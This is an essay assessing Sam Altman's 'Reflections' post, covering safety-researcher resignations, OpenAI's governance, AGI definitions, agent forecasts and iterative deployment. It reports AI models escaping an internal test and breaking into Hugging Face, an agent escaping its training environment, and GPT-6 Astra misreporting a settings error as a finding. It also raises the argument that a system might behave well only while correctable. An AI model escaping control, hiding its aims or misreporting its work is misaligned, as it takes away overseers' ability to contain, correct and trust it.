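In the post, Altman attributed the departures of senior colleagues to rapid growth and diverging interests. This explanation is fair for some of them. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI and left in October 2024, said he wanted more independence and more freedom to publish, but he also said that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI.

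*Reflections* gives a poor description of why Jan Leike left OpenAI. Leike and Ilya Sutskever had led the team working on how to control AI much more capable than people. When he resigned in May 2024, Leike wrote publicly that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman replied at the time, agreeing that OpenAI had a lot more to do. One can call this a case of diverging interests, but *Reflections* doesn't explain what the disagreement was about.

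Altman's remark about attacks from competitors does not fit Daniel Kokotajlo either. Kokotajlo worked on AI governance at OpenAI and left in April 2024, saying he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth.

Similar complaints have continued under the new structure. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026) reported that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. People who resign in public are not a fair sample of the staff, and some safety researchers have stayed. But those who left over safety gave specific reasons, and Altman's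 essay mentioned none of them.

### Who could fire Altman now?

Firing Altman in 2023 took the votes of four of the six directors. Today the company's board would have to dismiss him, and since October 2025 this has required two-thirds of the directors who are not employees, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026). The figure deserves some caution because it comes secondhand, through an e-commerce newsletter, from David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified as Musk's expert witness. If it is right, six of the eight eligible directors would have to agree, so any three could block his dismissal.

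The foundation can also replace the company's directors at any time. If this takes only an ordinary majority of its board, six of its eleven members could install directors willing to fire Altman. Kolter, Christiano and four others could form that majority. But those four would be removing colleagues from one board while still serving with them on the other, which is hard to imagine outside a crisis.

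Investors had no formal say in 2023. Now a two-thirds vote of shareholders can remove company directors, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. When the restructuring closed, the foundation held 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. If votes are proportional to shares, investors would need Microsoft's support to reach two-thirds against the foundation, and even then the foundation would choose the replacements. Shareholders would therefore struggle to reverse a firing quickly by voting.

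Staff and Microsoft didn't need a vote to put pressure on the board in 2023. Staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and nothing in the agreements with the attorneys general prevents a repeat. OpenAI also expects to be a public company in 2027 or sooner, after which a sudden dismissal could cut its value by billions within hours. The board's best protection would be to prepare a successor who wants the job, an inquiry that hears Altman's side, and reasons that employees can read. The present directors are better equipped to do this than the 2023 board was. But Altman is probably harder to dismiss than he was then, and the new board has shown no public sign of wanting to try.

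## Did OpenAI know how to build AGI?

OpenAI had not built AGI when Altman published "Reflections", and he did not claim it had. He wrote that the company was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". This claim to know a method is hard to test because the post neither describes the method nor gives a date. If AGI arrives after ten more years and several new discoveries, Altman and his critics could still disagree about whether OpenAI had the essentials in 2025. To test the claim fairly, one would have to settle what he meant by AGI, then examine how much progress the methods OpenAI had at the time have since produced.

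### Two definitions of AGI

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, but leaves open whether physical work counts and whether a system has to do whole jobs or only the tasks within them. Time magazine, reporting on the post, suggested that such a system could manage a complex coding project from start to finish or write a novel worthy of a Pulitzer Prize.

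OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft reportedly used a very different test for AGI. According to Time, the agreement defined AGI as a system capable of generating the maximum total profits to which OpenAI's earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's models once OpenAI achieved AGI, and OpenAI's board had "reasonable discretion" to decide when that had happened.

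A company could make $100 billion from an assistant that almost everyone finds useful but that cannot do most jobs, or build a system that is better than people at most jobs and earn far less because rivals sell the same thing. The definitions also implied different dates. OpenAI did not expect its first profit until 2029, but Altman told Bloomberg that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. In the same interview he called AGI "a very sloppy term". The phrase "as we have traditionally understood it" in "Reflections" presumably refers to the charter's definition, since that is the one OpenAI has always used in public.

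### Why Altman was confident

Early in the post, Altman writes that AI has moved to "the next paradigm of models that can do complex reasoning". OpenAI had released the first of these models, o1, in autumn 2024 and announced a stronger one, o3, that December.

Ordinary language models start answering immediately, but OpenAI trained o1 to write out a long stretch of reasoning first, in which it can try an approach, correct mistakes and start again. OpenAI did this with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens the patterns of reasoning that led to correct answers. This works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. OpenAI found that o1's accuracy rose as it used more computation to work on each answer. This gave the company a way to improve its models without making them bigger, at a time when news reports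 were suggesting that the results from bigger models had begun to disappoint.

OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. Earlier models had solved about 2%. OpenAI also reported results on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles designed so that models can't solve them from memory. o3 scored 75.7% on a low-compute setting and 87.5% with roughly 172 times as much computation.

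Some observers concluded that OpenAI was further along than it admitted. The writer Gwern Branwen argued that reasoning models could produce training data for their successors. Rumours that OpenAI already had AGI spread so widely that Altman denied them on 20 January 2025, two weeks after "Reflections" appeared. *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl* (Nolan, 2025) quotes his message, which said that OpenAI had not built AGI and would not release it the following month, and told fans to cut their expectations a hundredfold. Noam Brown, a leading OpenAI researcher, added that "plenty of unsolved research problems remain". His remark is slightly at odds with the claim that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, unless OpenAI could expect to solve all of those problems.

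### Marcus's objections, two years on

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published the most detailed reply to Altman's sentence a day after the post, in *Sam Altman thinks that AGI is basically a solved problem*. He listed weaknesses of language models that he had written about for years and argued that nobody had a "principled solution" to any of them. He had seen no evidence that AGI was near, but he did not rule it out.

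Others doubted Altman's confidence for more general reasons. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, had said of AGI on existing hardware that "any categorical declarations just feel sort of ungrounded". One of Marcus's readers pointed out that OpenAI had told investors for years that it was on the path to AGI and could hardly say anything else now. Altman's confidence was therefore weak evidence for the claim, though the claim could still be true.

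Marcus's central objection was that language models did well on questions that resembled their training data but could fail when the questions changed even slightly. He cited a study in which o1's performance on problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, fell by 30% after minor changes such as renaming the variables.

Later results in mathematics and on puzzles have weakened this objection. In November 2026 AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The model could not have looked up the proof, because nobody had written one. ARC-AGI-3, a successor to the puzzles that o3 attempted, puts a system in unfamiliar environments that it has to explore. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* that the model was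 more efficient than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

Marcus, though, had expected reasoning models to do well in "semi-closed domains", where developers can generate unlimited practice problems, and to struggle elsewhere. Mathematics is among the most closed domains, so evidence from ordinary office work is more useful for judging whether these models struggle outside such domains.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tried to automate some of its own work by giving six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results as they would grade a colleague's. The leading models met 65% of the requirements on average, but Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, still count this as failure because a manager would have rejected or sent back every task. Epoch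 repeated the exercise in November with newer models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the standard for employees on any task, as Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*.

This result makes the models look slightly worse than they were. Epoch had removed one task, making a basic chart, because a model could usually do it at the first attempt, so the test left out work that AI had already taken over. A small research organisation's work is also harder than much of what people do for a living. But the models still failed a good test of whether they could work without supervision.

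Marcus also complained about AI's lack of common sense, which now shows up as poor judgement. In Epoch's October test, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their word limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models. A competent junior researcher would probably have checked the settings first.

Ethan Mollick (2026) found similar gaps in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The model read the sources, built a website and wrote about each of the 35 major works on the list. Its first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a children's game. It fixed each problem within minutes of being told, but did not identify any of them on its own.

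Mollick's test also bears on hallucination, the tendency of language models to invent facts and sources, which Marcus attributed to their lack of reliable internal records. Fable used other AI agents to check its claims against the sources, and Mollick found no major errors when he checked them himself, partly with the help of other AI models. He thinks the remaining weaknesses of such models are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". Mollick is only one user, an enthusiast with early access, and the model also wrote confident interpretations of poems without considering what Auden had said about them. Still, hallucination is a much weaker argument against AGI than it was, even if developers have reduced it by adding checks rather than the database-like records Marcus wanted.

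Marcus's point about cost holds up better. He warned that reasoning was very expensive and that OpenAI might be unable to run o3 at a profit. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task on a composite benchmark run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. That is expensive for a chatbot, though cheap compared with paying an expert for an afternoon. Whether it is worth paying depends on how often somebody has to redo the work. The price charged to customers also doesn't show whether the provider makes money.

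Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thinks the company has since built AGI. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reported at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that he had declared AGI to be here. Mollick says "almost", but he uses an easier definition than the charter's: an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested models on difficult work in 11 valuable fields, including law, finance and chip design, and the best model scored 12%. The test is deliberately hard, so this score does not mean that AI can do only 12% of such work. But a system that outperformed people at most economically valuable work should score higher, and should pass at least some of Epoch's tasks.

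AGI has not arrived by the charter's definition, but Altman's claim was about the method, and on that he looks more right than Marcus. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to heavy investment in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, and the first two produced o1. This approach went much further in two years than Marcus's list of obstacles suggested it would. It may still fall short on judgement, in which case "we know how" will have been an overstatement.

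### Agents in the workforce

Altman's forecast about agents is easier to judge because it had a date. He wrote that "we may see" the first agents "join the workforce" in 2025 and "materially change the output of companies". The word "may" makes the forecast strictly impossible to refute, but if he meant that both were likely, he was partly right about agents joining the workforce and probably wrong about them materially changing companies' output.

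Companies did release agents in 2025. OpenAI launched Operator, which could use a web browser, in January and the programming agent Codex in May. Anthropic also released Claude Code that year. Programmers quickly adopted these tools.

Outside programming, the agents of 2025 did poorly at freelance work. The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI helped create, tests agents on 240 real freelance projects. The best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of them, or about six, to an acceptable standard. Of the failed submissions, 45.6% were not good enough for a paying client, and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, such as truncated videos or empty folders. The index tests complete projects, so an agent could have been a useful assistant on many of them and still failed. But Altman wrote of agents joining the workforce, and a freelancer who failed this often would not have kept getting work.

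There is less evidence about what companies produced. In October 2026, Hong and colleagues wrote that AI's economic impact seemed to be growing more slowly than its test scores. If that was still true then, agents are unlikely to have materially changed companies' output in 2025, except perhaps at some software firms.

Altman's forecast describes 2026 much better. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports that 20% of 1,106 employed American adults surveyed said AI now handled at least one task they had previously given to a colleague or contractor. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can fill in online forms, update customer records and test software, and the model scored 72.6% on a test of computer use at roughly 40 minutes per task. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn him $20,000 a year for 20 minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas,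 read public agendas from 201 local governments and proposed a service that would tell equipment salespeople about planned park and water projects. He thought the plan would have been impressive from a team of his business students. But he stopped before the agent could run the business, partly because he worried it would take customers' money and give them a poor service in return.

### Learning by releasing

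In the post, Altman only briefly defends iterative deployment as the best way to make AI safe. He went further in the Bloomberg interview, where he said that long-term risks were hard to imagine precisely but that "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn". His argument has merit, because small failures in weak systems do little harm and nobody can prepare well for problems that nobody has seen. A company that kept its work secret until it had an extremely powerful system would also give the rest of the world no time to prepare.

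Mowshowitz accepts much of this argument. He guesses that iterative deployment has been good for safety on balance so far, although it speeds up the race between companies and gets people used to changes that ought to alarm them. But he denies that developers can align superintelligence mainly by reacting to problems they observe in present systems. He does not spell out why in that post. A common argument is that developers can learn from mistakes only if they have a chance to correct them, and they might not get that chance with a system much more capable than they are. The system might also behave well while it was weak enough for people to correct, so experience with earlier versions would be misleading.

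OpenAI had written that it did not know how to reliably control superhuman AI, and in 2015 Altman called such AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Given these statements, Mowshowitz found the post's brief treatment of the risks hard to excuse.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, an incident that gives each side some support. It happened during an internal evaluation, so gradual release to the public could not have prevented it. But OpenAI managed to shut the models down and later based a new safety evaluation for GPT-6 Astra on the incident, which is how Altman said learning from experience would work. This worked here because people could recover from the mistake, while Mowshowitz's objection is about irreversible mistakes.

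The post also helped to inspire a well-known forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025). Its opening lines quote Altman's words about "superintelligence in the true sense of the word" and the "glorious future", then ask what that might look like. Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI the year before over its approach to AGI, but he and his colleagues treated Altman's words as a plan rather than as marketing. They wrote a detailed scenario in which AI surpasses people at every task during 2027. They called this roughly their median guess, and thought events could plausibly move up to five times faster or slower.

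AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, gave a more careful forecast for agents in mid-2025 than Altman had. Under the heading "Stumbling Agents", it predicted assistants that would be impressive in theory but unreliable in practice, while specialised coding agents began to transform programming. This was close to what happened. The scenario also raises a difficulty for iterative deployment, because its fictional company uses its AI internally to speed up its own research, and the public can't learn much from systems it doesn't see.

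### From "glorious future" to limits

Altman's language about the future became bolder over the year and a half after the post. In his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", he argued that the transformation brought by AI would be gradual and that each new ability would soon seem routine. "Singularity" is an old term for the point when machine intelligence overtakes humanity and progress becomes unpredictable. In July 2026, days after news of the Hugging Face incident, he said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity."

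Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group disagreed in an interview for *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He said the models had escaped to complete a task that people had assigned, and that they had not set their own goals or shown that they could sustain themselves. Altman's version of the singularity is also hard to disprove. If it arrives gradually while daily life goes on as normal, almost any new capability can count as a sign of it.

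Altman's tone changed on 30 November 2026, when he and Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. In *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Frank Landymore (2026) sarcastically implied that Altman was himself in a position to do something about it. OpenAI's answer is that a cautious company will fall behind without shared rules. It says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its training environment, and that this had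 "a real competitive cost".

Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick. But reinforcement learning rewards a model for solving problems rather than predicting text, so it could make a model much more capable without improving its perplexity. This is a serious problem for the proposal because reinforcement learning turned language models into the reasoning models behind Altman's confidence in January 2025.

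The proposal departs from "ship product and learn" by asking for evidence of safety before each step rather than after it. It gives Mowshowitz part of what he wanted. But as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, neither Altman nor Brockman said where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.
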